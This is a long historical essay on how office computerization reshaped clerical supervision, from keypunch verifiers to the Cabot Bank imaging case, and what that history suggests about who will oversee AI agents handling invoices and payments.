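# What office computerization teaches about who ends up supervising AI agents at work

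## What supervising office work involves, and how computers changed it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. Suppose a firm gives its supplier invoices to a handful of agents, which read each invoice, compare it with the order, enter it in the accounts and prepare the payment. The job of checking the results and stopping an agent that gets them wrong could go to the finance manager, a clerk hired for the purpose, whichever employee started the agent that morning, or another program.

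Firms faced a similar change between the 1950s and the 1990s, when they moved much of their clerical work onto computers. With each new system, they had to decide who would watch, check and correct the work that remained. Office computerization was slow, and for a long time it did not reduce the share of workers in office jobs. *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, a newsletter essay on labor-market history from Forked Lightning, puts office and administrative support at 12.7 percent of American workers at its peak in 1980, about 25 years after the first business computers, and at 6.8 percent in 2022. The record therefore covers both the growth and the decline of clerical employment.

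### The parts of supervision

Supervising invoice work involves at least five activities. The first is assigning the work, which means deciding who or what handles which invoices, and within what limits. The others are watching the work as it happens, checking finished or half-finished work for errors, correcting it by fixing the entry, changing the instructions or stopping the work, and answering for the result, such as explaining to an auditor why the firm paid a supplier twice.

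In a small office one person may do all five, but large offices split them up long ago. *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a study written for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency, describes an office it calls "industrial", a production line for paper. Typists, log-in clerks, validation clerks and signature-control clerks each did one step, and each group had its own supervisor. A validation clerk checked other people's work all day, but those people answered to a different supervisor, who could give them orders but might never see their errors.

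It helps to distinguish checking, which is finding errors, from supervision, which includes the authority to direct the work and to stop it. Some firms added a great deal of checking while taking away supervision.

### Mainframes and keypunch rooms

Invoices were among the first work that businesses gave to computers. *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960) describes 20 private offices that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics visited, each with a computer system that sold for over a million dollars. The offices first used the computers for large, repetitive jobs such as payroll, customer billing and accounts payable (paying suppliers' bills). Nearly all of them already ran on punched cards, so the computer was one more step in the long mechanization of office work. Haigh makes the same point about business computing from 1954 to 1958 in *The Chromium-Plated Tabulator*.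 Managers had heard promises of a revolution, but they got a hybrid of the new machines and their existing card equipment, people and attitudes.

The typical job of this stage was keypunch operator. Nearly all keypunch operators were women. The Computer History Museum's *Data entry* notes that employers regarded keypunching as clerical and therefore as "women's work". An operator typed figures from paper forms onto machine-readable cards. A second operator then typed the same figures on a machine called a verifier, which compared her keystrokes with the holes in the card and notched the card's edge if they matched. The second operator's job was to catch errors, but she had no authority over anyone.

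A few managers held the authority. *How ‘Automation’ Made America Work Harder*, a historian's essay in Zocalo Public Square, describes Mary Roberge's job at a large Massachusetts insurer in the 1950s. Her office had 20 female clerks for every male manager, strict limits on bathroom breaks and no coffee breaks. The essay is critical of employers and this example covers only one office, but the conditions it describes fit the production line that the Office of Technology Assessment described.

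The computer also brought in a small new group who controlled the work in a different way, by writing the computer's instructions. About seven in ten of the new computer posts in Weinberg's offices were in programming and planning, and the typical recruit to that work was a man between 25 and 34 with some college education. Only 52 of the 915 people in the new posts came from the units whose work the computer had taken over, which had about 2,800 employees, so the people who knew the old work best mostly did not end up running the new machine. Only nine people were laid off in the first year, but the offices had trouble finding suitable places for long-service staff, especially supervisors. Weinberg studied large offices in prosperous years, soon after the change, so the low number of layoffs may be a poor guide to harder times.

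### Terminals and word processing

In the 1970s and 1980s clerks typed into terminals connected to the mainframe, and from about 1978 firms also began to buy small word processors and personal computers. The typical job was word-processing operator, often in a central pool that typed for a whole department. In the pools that divided the work most, some operators typed, others proofread and others made the corrections. Barbara Baran and Suzanne Teegarden, researchers quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, described the work in such centers as paced by the machine and often supervised by it too. At least one of the five parts of supervision, watching, had started to pass to the equipment.

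Once computers produced the accounts, bank staff went from doing the banking to monitoring the computer as it did the work. Paul Adler of Harvard, whose research the same study draws on, listed "supervision by signature" among the tasks that disappeared. Accountants now spent their time tracking down anomalies that the system had listed. New kinds of error and fraud also appeared.

Handling exceptions, the cases that an automatic process cannot settle, is probably the older kind of work most similar to overseeing an AI agent. Both have the same weakness. The system lists only the anomalies it detects, so the list omits unflagged errors, which are mistakes that the system passes on as correct.

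### Networks and document imaging

The third stage was beginning in 1985 and reached most large offices in the 1990s. Networks let a clerk at one desk call up records from all over the firm. Document imaging stored pictures of paper documents, so several people could look at the same form (or, in banks, the same check) without anyone carrying it from desk to desk.

The job that goes with this stage is the customer-service clerk who handles a whole case. The Office of Technology Assessment describes an early example at a bank that issued international letters of credit, which are promises to pay a seller abroad once certain conditions are met. Each letter originally took 14 workers, 23 steps and three days. Customers with a question had to find the one worker who had the right information, and if they wanted a change, the whole process started again. The bank then gave each worker a terminal,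 a database and a set of clients, and had that worker do every step. Similarly, an American Express representative with access to the full account could answer a query, adjust a credit, stop the automatic payment reminders or issue a special statement.

Responsibility for correcting errors had moved down to the clerk. But the agency added that a broader job does not always bring more freedom, because a computer can time and count the work done on it. A clerk could gain the power to fix a customer's account and be monitored more closely at the same time.

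The agency concluded that mainframes probably reinforced central control and assembly-line work, while later systems allowed firms to put the divided tasks back together. Computers went first to offices where managers had already cut the work into standard pieces, so the assembly line was partly there before the machine. The later systems did not force firms to recombine tasks, and Baran and Teegarden thought insurers would probably keep the production line for standard policies and use teams for specialized ones. As the agency pointed out, the evidence is mostly case studies, few of which followed the same office over several years.

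### What AI agents do in offices at the end of 2026

The new software handles more consecutive steps of the work. Bacudo (2026), in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, describes agents that read invoices, match them against purchase orders, write to suppliers, make payments and reconcile the accounts. They refer a decision to a person when it falls outside preset limits. Microsoft sells agents for its Business Central accounting software that can run accounts payable from end to end, and finance leaders have to decide where people step in, according to ITWeb's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026), which was issued by a consultancy that works with the product. Aion, a finance platform for growing businesses, launched an agent with stricter controls in November 2026. Every payment waits until someone with approval rights signs in and approves it, and typing "yes"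 into a chat is not enough (AI AdValorem, *The AI Finance Desk*, 2026).

These accounts describe what the products are for, come mostly from people with an interest in selling them, and give no error rates. They do show two different ways of placing a human in the process. In one, the agent asks a person only about cases outside its limits, so a wrong payment within those limits goes out unchecked. In the other, every payment waits for approval, which gives someone a chance to check it, though that person may approve it without looking.

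Firms seem to be adopting AI faster than they are organizing to use it. O'Bannon (2026), in *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI*, cites a report in which 67 percent of finance teams already used AI in accounts payable, but only 39 percent had built the operating model to use it at scale. The 67 percent includes AI of any kind, so the share using AI agents may well be smaller.

The office machines that came before AI agents followed explicit rules. Van Ness (1962), in *Principles of Punched Card Data Processing*, told readers that the machine "does not think" and could be relied on to react exactly the same way whenever conditions were the same. Offices wanted that consistency because clerks got bored and made mistakes. It also made the machine easier to oversee. If a payroll program applied the wrong overtime rate, it did so for everyone on overtime, and a programmer could find the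 faulty instruction and change it.

An agent works out many of its steps from what it finds, using a model that learned from examples. It can handle an invoice in an odd layout that would have stopped an older program and sent the paper to a clerk. But nobody wrote a rule for that invoice, so there is none for a checker to look up. The agent may also misread one credit note and get the next one right. Yesterday's correct result is still good evidence about today's, but with a tested program and clean input it was nearly a guarantee. The spending limits and approval steps around an agent are usually ordinary rules like those in older programs.

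Another difference is how much a single piece of software can access. Firms have long divided up financial tasks, so that the person who orders the goods is not the one who approves the invoice or releases the payment. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (PYMNTS, 2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, the accounts and the payment system can combine these roles in a single identity. The old paper-passing office was slow and often maddening for customers, but a bad payment had to get past several people.

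### Four answers, and what any of them would need

Some people expect the work of supervising these agents to move up to a smaller number of managers, because software lets each manager oversee more. Others expect firms to create specialist checking jobs, as they did in the keypunch room. A third group thinks every employee who uses an agent becomes its supervisor, whatever their job title. A fourth expects other software to do most of the supervising, with people handling whatever it passes up to them.

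Whoever oversees the work needs information, skill, time, authority and a reason to use them. Older offices had problems with each of these, and the Office of Technology Assessment recorded many of the cases.

On the production line, generally no one employee had all the information needed to correct an error, so mistakes persisted or built on one another, and papers might go round several times before someone corrected them. Some automated debt-collection systems similarly left workers with no understanding of a case beyond the notes on the screen.

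Skill can also be lost less noticeably. Managers in banking said that new employees who had only worked on the automated system understood the system but did not necessarily understand banking. Someone who approves invoices today may have spent years entering them by hand and knows what a wrong one looks like, but it is less clear how an approver in 2036 would learn that.

Employers can easily promise workers enough time and then take it away. The agency's extreme case was the directory-assistance operator, who might have to take a call every 30 seconds because the computer kept sending them. An approver with several hundred payments waiting at the end of the day is in a similar position.

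The best example of how computers changed supervisors' authority comes from a factory that made aircraft instruments. After it brought in a computerized planning system, only the production-support staff in the office could override the system when its automatic response was inappropriate, which happened often. Supervisors on the factory floor, who had previously dealt with such cases themselves, now had to ask permission, even though they could still see that something was wrong.

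People who design supervision are most likely to overlook whether the supervisor has a reason to act, since no screen or org chart shows it. "Everything is speed in the work now," one insurance clerk complained in the period that Zocalo Public Square describes, and a clerk working under that pressure loses by stopping to query a doubtful figure. The same would be true of a person who approves an AI agent's payments and hears about every late payment but never about a wrong one. That person could have the full file, long experience, enough time and the power to refuse, and still have good reason to click "approve".

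## The view that supervision moves up to fewer managers

The idea that computers would leave supervision to fewer managers is almost as old as business computing. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, American business-school professors, predicted in their article "Management in the 1980s" that large companies would come to need far fewer middle managers. People who now expect a few managers to run a company's AI agents are making much the same argument.

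### The middle manager as a messenger

Middle managers sit between top executives and first-line supervisors, and Leavitt and Whisler thought they mostly carried information, passing reports up and orders down. Suppose a regional finance manager in the 1950s collected figures on unpaid invoices from six supervisors every month, summarized them on one page for the finance director, and brought back a new rule about which suppliers to pay first. If a computer could send the director the figures and a programmer could write the rule into the payment program, the company would not need the manager for either task.

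Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, set out this argument and reviewed sixteen studies that bear on it. Its supporters expected companies to centralize by bringing separate business units together and moving decisions towards the top. Most of the middle managers who kept their jobs would do more routine work and move down towards daily operations. A few would rise into top jobs, with more creative work and control over a wider range of decisions. The company would be shaped like an hourglass, with executives in the upper half, many clerks and first-line supervisors in the lower half, and very few people in between.

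The hourglass still has first-line supervisors in it, so the prediction was more about authority than about checking. Somebody would still check the clerks' work for mistakes, but people higher up would decide what the clerks should do.

Leavitt and a colleague, David Klahr, later worked through an example in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, the payroll of a large manufacturer before computers. There were too many sums for one person, so the company needed a hierarchy in which some people did the calculations and others handed out the steps and made sure the results fitted together. A computer program could do the sums, and a fairly simple controlling program could also do many of the coordinating and supervising steps, so the office needed fewer supervisors as well as fewer clerks.

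Executives would also be able to see results for themselves. Leavitt (1963), in *The Manager of Tomorrow*, a talk on training managers, observed that companies often could not tell whether a marketing or advertising decision had worked, so they had to judge the manager who made it instead. He expected faster and better information to put that manager in "a clear and bright spotlight". He also expected fewer and bigger decisions, because more of the information would be held centrally. His example was the person who runs a large part of an automated power plant, who has more influence than before and also carries "a ponderous and almost frightening load".

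In some ways the argument works better for AI agents than it did for clerks. Clerical supervisors had to deal with rotas, training, sick leave and quarrels, and agents create none of that work. If the agent software records each step, a finance manager can check a payment directly instead of asking a supervisor to ask a clerk. A manager can also set one rule for every agent, such as no payments over $5,000 without approval, and have it take effect the same afternoon, whereas supervisors have to explain and enforce a memo to sixty clerks. On this view, one person can properly oversee many more agents than clerks, though how many is a separate question.

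Some current writers for managers assume that managers will supervise AI agents. Fisher and Touzani (2025), a management professor and the head of an AI company, tell managers that they will soon lead teams of AIs, and that they will have to decide which model gets which task, delegate it well, and be accountable for the work. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, likewise say that an agent still needs a boss. That is a reason to give every agent a supervisor, but a thousand agents could share one supervisor or be divided among a hundred, so the case for fewer managers needs a different argument.

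### What researchers found in computerized offices

Several researchers studied companies that had bought computers and found roughly what Leavitt and Whisler had predicted. Ida Hoos, who published her results in 1960, interviewed union representatives and office workers of every rank, from top managers to keypunch operators. She found that companies had combined functions and business units and moved decisions upwards. They had also merged middle managers' jobs and substantially reduced their number. Her evidence is stronger because she did not rely on executives alone, who might easily have described the company they hoped to have. But Pinsonneault and Kraemer point out that she studied too few organizations to represent the several industries she covered.

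Whisler tested the prediction himself by interviewing people in 19 insurance companies. He concluded, in work published in 1970, that computerization had reduced the number of management levels and centralized decisions. The remaining middle managers' work had become more routine, which fit the hourglass prediction. But Whisler was not the ideal judge of his own forecast, and all 19 companies were in one industry, the one where the forecast was most likely to hold. Klahr and Leavitt note that an insurance company handles a great deal of information and very few physical objects, so a computer program can stand in for most of its structure, which would not work for a car manufacturer. Paying invoices is also nearly pure information work, so Whisler's insurers may be a better guide to it than a more varied sample would be.

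Floyd Mann and Lawrence Williams (1960) studied a power company that was putting its customer accounts on a computer. They held unstructured interviews with managers at all levels and found that decisions had moved up and the organization had become more formal. The company eliminated several tedious jobs and some higher-level jobs whose holders made minor decisions. Those higher-level jobs are relevant here because deciding whether to let a slightly late payment through is a minor decision. But the company's overall job grades did not change, and the remaining jobs were more varied than the eliminated ones. Pinsonneault and Kraemer count the study as only indirect evidence on the number of middle managers. It is better evidence about authority, though it covers only one firm.

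Authority can also stay at headquarters when the work moves elsewhere. In Barbara Baran's 1985 study of the insurance industry, companies dispersed work to field offices but kept directing it centrally. A company with AI agents working for twenty branches could likewise set all the agents' limits from headquarters.

Studies of newer systems mostly had similar results. At General Motors, an information system let top managers bypass the usual channels to get information that middle managers had controlled. Kevin Crowston and two colleagues (1986) studied the use of computer conferencing, an early form of group messaging, during a merger of two divisions that handled pay and benefits. Decisions moved up and the number of line middle managers fell, but the number of staff specialists higher in the hierarchy rose, and total headcount stayed the same. Some of the old managers' work may have moved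 to people with different titles. The merger could also explain much of the change, since combining two divisions usually leaves some surplus managers.

The widest study, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (1988), used figures for the whole US economy from 1975 to 1985. Industries that increased their spending on information technology tended to employ fewer managers, and the full effect could take up to five years to appear. This is a correlation, and something else, such as foreign competition, could have pushed companies both to buy computers and to cut managers.

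These studies give stronger support to the claim that authority moved up than to the claim that managers disappeared. Only Hoos defined "middle manager". In the others, the term might cover anyone from a first-level supervisor to a manager just below the junior executives, and a company could easily lose one and keep the other. Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the findings were consistent but needed more support, and they judged the studies that found more managers after computerization to be the stronger group.

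By 1966 even Leavitt had softened his position. He and Klahr conceded that middle line managers had not been "swept away", and that the centralization of decisions was much less apparent than the centralization of information. Some companies used a central store of information to make decisions centrally, but in others people at all levels drew on such a store and made as many decisions as before, or more. This is a problem for the view that supervision of agents will move up, because a complete record of what every agent did makes it equally possible for the finance director or a clerk in the branch office to take charge.

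Drucker, a management writer with a very large following, was blunter. He wrote in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that few predictions had failed so quickly or so completely, because middle management began to boom just as experts were announcing its end, and the boom lasted twenty years. He was right about the forecast, but the boom is weaker evidence about the effect of computers, since companies were growing for many other reasons and might have hired even more managers without them. By 1988, according to Pinsonneault and Kraemer, Drucker was himself forecasting that American companies would cut middle management by more than 60 percent within a decade.

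### How many supervisors were left

Interviews at a few companies cannot establish what happened across the economy. National figures exist for clerical supervisors, but they are easy to misread. In the US census, the number of clerical supervisors appears to rise by 165 percent between 1970 and 1980, which would contradict the prediction that there would be fewer of them. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, show that most of this rise came from a change in the Census Bureau's list of occupations, which in 1980 separated supervisors from the workers they supervised. The census probably counted someone who ran a computer room as a computer operator in 1970, but counted them as a supervisor in 1980.

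Hunt and Hunt put more trust in the Current Population Survey, a regular government survey of households. In its figures, the number of clerical supervisors grew by 35 percent between 1972 and 1982, while the number of clerical workers as a whole grew by 29 percent. The number of supervisors per clerical worker therefore rose by about 5 percent.

For the years before 1972, Hunt and Hunt give census counts of women, which they adjusted for consistency. The number of women who were clerical supervisors grew from about 18,500 in 1950 to about 51,400 in 1970, a factor of 2.8, while the number of women in clerical work overall grew by a factor of 2.4. These counts are only a rough guide because they leave out men, who still held 42 percent of the supervisors' posts in 1972. But neither set of figures suggests that offices were managing with fewer supervisors per clerk as mainframes and terminals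 spread.

This result is consistent with Leavitt and Whisler's prediction, because their hourglass kept its first-line supervisors. It is harder to reconcile with the view that the direct oversight of agents will pass to a few managers, because that level of supervision did not shrink. Defenders of that view have two reasonable replies. First, job titles do not measure authority. The floor supervisors in the aircraft-instrument factory kept their posts but lost the power to override the planning system. Second, the number of supervisors grew because the number of clerks did. If agents replace most of the clerks in an office, their supervisors may go too, and the figures from 1950 to 1982 do not rule that out.

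The upper part of the hierarchy did get flatter later. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf used records of managers' jobs and reporting lines in more than 300 large American companies from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. More managers came to report directly to the chief executive, and there were fewer levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions. This is much better evidence than interviews because it follows reporting lines over time, but it covers people who run whole divisions, not people who check invoices. A shorter chain of command also doesn't by itself mean tighter control from the top. A chief executive with twice as many direct reports may know more about each division, or may have to leave each division head alone more often.

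### Are companies cutting managers because of AI?

The current version of the argument often treats middle management as a bottleneck. In the newspaper column *Could AI wipe out middle management?*, Liu notes that American growth has averaged around two percent a year for 150 years, despite steam engines, electricity and computers. The economist Chad Jones has remarked that computers now have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, while his own productivity as a researcher has perhaps doubled or tripled. Liu's explanation is that a technology makes a large difference only if it deals with the weakest link, which in a company could well be the middle managers.

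This view has some merit, because faster agents don't help if the payments they prepare in seconds then wait two days for a signature. But if the company removes the manager who signs and moves the right to approve up to the finance director, the payments wait for the finance director, who probably has less time for them. The company benefits only if it also decides that many of the payments need no approval, and that reduces supervision rather than moving it to fewer people.

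Announcements of job cuts are poor evidence on whether any of this is happening. In October 2025 Amazon said it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. Beth Galetti, its head of personnel, told staff that the company needed fewer layers, and in the same message described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least for now, and attributed them to the company's culture. Both statements can be true, but outsiders can tell very little from them about how many managers lost their jobs because software had taken over their work.

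Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite a 1988 estimate that information technology had eliminated about two million middle-management jobs in the United States, almost a third of the total. They also cite a 1991 report that blamed it for most of a wave of layoffs in Britain, including 11,000 at NatWest and 5,000 at British Telecom. But companies were also coping with recession, foreign competition and new regulation, and many were restructuring to save money. Information technology probably made the restructuring easier rather than causing it. Executives also have some incentive to attribute layoffs to new technology, because that sounds better than admitting they hired too many people.

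Surveys give slightly more direct evidence about actual teams. Betterworks, which sells performance-management software, surveyed 521 HR and business leaders at director level or above in the United States and Britain. *Managers face heavier workloads as AI adds pressure* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 47 percent of them said managers now lead larger teams than they did three years ago. That fits the prediction, but the figure reflects leaders' impressions rather than counts of who reports to whom, and it doesn't show how much larger the teams are. A team can also grow because the company hired more staff, without any manager losing a job.

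The other answers in the survey fit the prediction less well. Only 10 percent of the leaders expected AI to make managers less important, and more than 80 percent said the manager's role had grown over the three years. About 78 percent said that their managers oversee people who use AI tools, agents or both. In those companies, an employee often uses the software directly, and the manager may never learn what an agent did unless the employee mentions it. Betterworks also warns that AI will add to the pressure on managers unless companies take other tasks away from them. That is a problem for the whole argument, because managers can supervise more people and agents only if the software frees up time.

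Firmer evidence would come from personnel records of who reports to whom in companies before and after they adopted agents, compared with similar companies that did not. But even very good records from 2026 could be too early to settle the matter if the five-year lag that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found also applies to agents.

### The reply that agents need middle managers

Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, accepts much of the argument. In *AI agents need middle managers too*, Lee (2026) agrees that when it becomes very cheap to move and reconcile a company's information, the jobs built around doing so must change, but thinks the agents themselves will need middle managers. Lee still expects AI to take many jobs, and in December 2026 called a forecast of 40 percent "very conservative", as Ganglani (2026) reports in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than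 40%*.

The disagreement with Leavitt and Whisler is about how much of a middle manager's job was carrying messages. Two AI agents may apply different rules to the same supplier, or a purchasing agent may keep ordering goods that a finance agent keeps refusing to pay for. Someone who knows both departments and has authority over both has to notice the conflict and decide which agent is right. A finance director has the authority, but may not know that the supplier always sends a corrected invoice in the last week of the month. A regional manager in the 1950s would probably have known, and would have mentioned it when passing the figures up. The director of a company with four hundred agents can look up any of their payments in seconds, but first needs a reason to check a particular one.

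## The view that automation creates new checking jobs

One view is that firms that use AI agents will hire people whose main job is to find errors in the agents' work, as firms did when they computerized clerical work. These checkers would have little authority. They might send a payment back, but they would not decide which agents the company runs or what limits the agents have.

On this view, when a machine takes over the routine part of a job, the checking that took each clerk a few minutes a day becomes full-time work for a few people. Suppose a clerk enters 100 invoices a day and notices in passing that two look wrong. An agent that enters 5,000 a day saves the typing, but nobody is reading the invoices any more, and if two in every hundred are still wrong, someone has to find 100 a day. A person who does nothing else gets good at it, and the employer can recruit, train and pay for that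 skill.

### A bank that put the same technology on two floors

The most detailed example comes from one of the 20 largest banks in the United States, which processed 2.8 million checks a day in the 1990s. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) call it "Cabot Bank" and compare two of its departments after both got the same new technology. In 1994 the bank introduced document imaging for checks, with a camera that photographed the front and back of each one as it ran through a sorting machine. The bank also bought software that read the dollar amounts.

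The research began in April 1998 with a long interview with the vice-president in charge of both departments and two senior managers. Over the next 15 months the economists held 25 interviews with hourly workers, supervisors and managers, including six people who had spent more than 20 years in their department and six who were fairly new. They watched the work for about ten hours on each floor, and the bank gave them its records of productivity and pay. They began four years after the cameras arrived, so their account of the old jobs relies on those records, trade journals and what long-serving staff remembered.

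### Deposits: a job made of finding errors

The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. Until the mid-1990s this work centered on the proof machine operator, who both did the work and checked it. A large store might send in several hundred checks with a deposit slip and a paper tape from its adding machine. The operator took out the staples, turned all the checks the same way, keyed in the amount of each one and compared the total with the slip. If the totals did not match, she searched the tape and the checks for the reason. She might have mistyped an amount, the store might have listed one wrongly, or a check might have gone missing on the way.

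After 1994 the software tried to read the amount on each check first, and by 1999 it could read about 57 percent of them. Images of the rest went to a high-speed keyer, who looked only at the figures on the right of the check. If the figures were unclear, a slower keyer looked at the whole check and compared them with the amount in words. The computer then added up each deposit and compared the total with the deposit slip. When the two did not match, a worker with the new title of "image balancer" found and corrected the error on screen.

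| Job | Task | Hourly pay (1998 dollars) | Workers per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof machine operator, 1988 | All of the steps | $10.03 | 67 |
| Check preparer, 1998 | Removing staples, turning checks the same way | $9.51 | 16 |
| Keyer, 1998 | Reading amounts that the software could not | $10 plus a bonus for speed and accuracy | 15 |
| Image balancer, 1998 | Finding and correcting errors in deposits | $11.00 | 22 |

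The bank needed 53 people for each million checks instead of 67, about a fifth fewer. Of those 53, 22 (42 percent) were image balancers, a new job that consisted entirely of finding and fixing errors.

Managers filled the balancer job mostly with former proof machine operators, who already knew how deposits go wrong. Training consisted of 36 hours in a classroom, starting with computer games to get people used to a mouse, followed by two weeks of help from an experienced balancer. Most operators managed the change, and balancers earned about 10 percent more than operators had. People who knew the old work did much better here than in the offices Weinberg described in 1960, where few such workers got the new computer posts.

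The bank had created a checking job, but the 42 percent doesn't show that it was doing more checking. The old operators had also balanced deposits, among their other tasks, and the study gives no figure for how much of their time this took. If it took a third, the 67 operators were already doing about 22 people's worth of balancing, the same amount as in 1998.

The balancers also had a great advantage in the deposit slip, a separate record of what the total should be. A misread amount would normally make the totals disagree, so the balancers did not have to look through thousands of correct deposits for a wrong one. A purchase order can do the same job for an invoice, but only if there is one and it is correct.

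The amount of this work depended partly on how strict the software was set to be. The software sometimes misread an amount and sometimes rejected one it had read correctly. Misreadings were especially expensive, because an employee or a customer might find them only later, and someone then had to correct them by hand. A stricter setting would presumably have meant fewer misreadings but more work for the keyers. The bank chose the setting that minimized the total cost of processing rather than the number of errors. A firm that uses agents makes a similar choice when it decides how doubtful an invoice must be before it goes to a person, and that choice largely determines how many people it needs.

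### Exceptions: the same cameras, broader jobs

About 3 percent of checks were exceptions and went upstairs. They included overdrafts, checks customers had asked the bank to stop, checks on closed accounts and suspected frauds. In the early 1990s each clerk upstairs handled one type. A clerk who verified signatures on checks over $2,000 found the customer's signature card in a file, compared the two signatures and, if they differed, filled in a form for someone with more authority. A check could pass through three or four levels before reaching someone who could make the final decision.

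This arrangement caused errors of its own. A customer who was short of cash might write several checks and then ask the bank to stop them. One large check could then be an overdraft, a stopped payment and a signature to verify, all at once. Three clerks would each search a large box for it, none of them would see the whole problem, and the customer might pay two fees, one of them charged in error. If the customer complained at a branch, the branch had no single person upstairs to call.

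The vice-president wanted to do more than speed up the search for paper. Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about their jobs, and the clerks agreed that the bank should divide the work by customer account instead of by type of exception. After 80 hours of training, each clerk took a block of accounts and handled everything that went wrong on them.

The bank reorganized the jobs before the imaging cameras were ready, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. The department had needed 650 people to handle 65,000 exceptions a day. After the reorganization, while still working on paper, it needed 530, which surprised the managers. A year after imaging arrived, it needed 470. Reorganization therefore accounted for 120 of the 180-person reduction in staff needed, and imaging for 60.

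Those who stayed did better, with average pay of $13.50 an hour in 1998, compared with $10.64 for hourly staff before the change, both in 1998 dollars. The paper dates the lower figure to 1993, but the authors' plainer account, the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), dates it to 1988. The 27 percent rise may be slightly overstated, because the earlier figure excludes the fifth of the staff in higher-level jobs and the later one may include them. That group, whose jobs the bank classed as requiring independent work, initiative or the supervision of others, grew from 20 to 35 percent of the department. Employers don't have to pay such staff overtime, which gives them a reason to classify more jobs this way. Autor and colleagues considered this explanation, but nobody mentioned it in several frank interviews.

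Comparing the two floors gives the most encouraging figures for anyone who expects agents to leave people a lot of work. In 1998, 148 people in the main jobs downstairs processed 2.8 million checks a night, while 470 people upstairs handled 65,000 exceptions. The small share of checks that needed individual attention took about three times as many people as the routine processing of all the checks. Similarly, a company whose agents settle 97 of every 100 invoices could have most of its remaining clerks working on the other three.

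But the upstairs clerks both identified problems and fixed them, so they were not specialist checkers. By one manager's estimate, about 15 percent of the old staff, or 98 people, had spent their days verifying signatures, which was as much a checking job as the image balancer's. The reorganization abolished that job and gave the task to everyone in the department. So the same bank, using the same technology, created a checking job on one floor and got rid of one on the other.

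### Why the two floors went opposite ways

Handing paper checks from one worker to another took time, which the economists suspect is why a single operator originally did everything downstairs. Once workers could pass along images in almost no time, it made sense to give largely unrelated tasks to different people. For example, removing staples does not help anyone read bad handwriting, and someone who reads handwriting very fast is more useful doing that than removing staples.

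The tasks upstairs were connected. A clerk who sees an order to stop a payment can expect a false overdraft on the same account and prevent the second fee before the bank charges it. Dividing those tasks among specialists loses that knowledge, however quickly the images travel.

The people in charge also wanted different things. Downstairs, managers adopted the standard plan the equipment supplier recommended. Upstairs, where customer service mattered more, the vice-president wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". According to a Cabot manager, some other banks bought the same kind of imaging but kept their exceptions clerks specialized, so the technology alone did not determine how the work was divided.

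In an invoice office, a pool of specialist checkers is a sensible way to find an agent's errors if they are isolated, such as a misread total here and there. If the errors are connected, the office may do better with one person per group of suppliers. Someone who sees a duplicate invoice, a missing credit note and a sudden change of bank details on one supplier's account can recognize a possible fraud, while three checkers who each handle one of them would notice only a small oddity.

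A study of one bank can show that both results are possible, but not which is more common. The study also does not report error rates before and after the change, so it cannot show whether balancers caught more mistakes than the old operators, or whether customers upstairs stopped paying two fees. The productivity figures came from the bank's managers, and the economists had no independent source to check them against.

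The growth in jobs downstairs doesn't clearly show that automation creates work. The number of people there rose from 67 to 148 in ten years, but the number of checks nearly tripled, largely because Cabot bought other banks. Those banks presumably already had people processing the same checks, so many of the extra jobs had probably just moved from them to Cabot.

### Verifiers, control clerks and computer auditors

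Specialist checking was much older than the image balancer. When the first business computers arrived, keypunch verifiers were already checking other operators' cards by retyping every one. The verifier's machine was nearly the same as the one that punched the cards. IT History Society's *IBM 056 Card Verifier* lists a red error lens as the main visible difference on the 1949 model. According to Columbia University's computing history, an expert keypunch operator could punch 200 cards an hour, and there was a huge market for such operators in the 1950s and 1960s.

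The method required very little judgment, since the verifier only typed and the machine found the mismatches. That matters because checking is at least as dull as the work itself, and Van Ness warned that people could take enough care with small volumes but not with large ones. A bored verifier who typed a wrong digit would usually cause a mismatch and notice it, whereas a bored person reading through finished work may miss the errors in it.

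Having a second operator retype each form had two weaknesses. If the form gave the wrong overtime rate, both operators would copy it and the card would pass. The second entry also doubled the typing. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a clerk who enters the same invoice from scratch without seeing the agent's version. That would be a good check, but it would use up most of the savings.

Verifying gradually stopped being a separate job. IBM's 129, from 1971, had a switch that turned it from a punch into a verifier, as ManualsLib's *129 Card Data Recorder/Machine Description* shows. It held a card's keystrokes in memory, so operators could correct a mistake before any hole was punched. Then clerks began to type straight into terminals, where a program could immediately reject an impossible date or account number. Typing everything twice became hard to justify for ordinary business records,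 though some medical researchers still do it.

Data control clerks worked between the computer room and the rest of the firm. Suppose the purchasing department sent 50 invoices with a slip that gave their total as $48,210. The control clerk logged the bundle in, passed it to the keypunch room and, after the computer had run, compared the total on the printout with the slip. If the printout showed $43,210, someone had probably mistyped a digit. Clerks also checked totals that meant nothing in themselves, such as the sum of all the supplier numbers, which would change if an operator skipped an invoice or charged it to the wrong supplier. They returned rejected items to the department concerned and kept them on a list until the department sent them back.

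A control clerk had more power than a verifier because the clerk could often hold back a printout until the totals agreed, but the clerk could not tell the purchasing department or the programmers what to do. The job depended on work arriving in bundles, so it shrank as terminals replaced the bundles and programs took over the adding and comparing. Cabot's deposit slips are a late example of the same technique. The computer compared the totals, and a person stepped in only when they differed.

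Computer auditors had a different history. In the 1950s and 1960s, many auditors took a sample of paper documents, calculated what the results should be and compared them with the computer's printout. This became harder as firms stopped keeping a paper record of each step. Some auditors began to test the programs directly. They made up transactions with deliberate errors, such as a payment to a supplier that did not exist, and checked whether the program rejected them.

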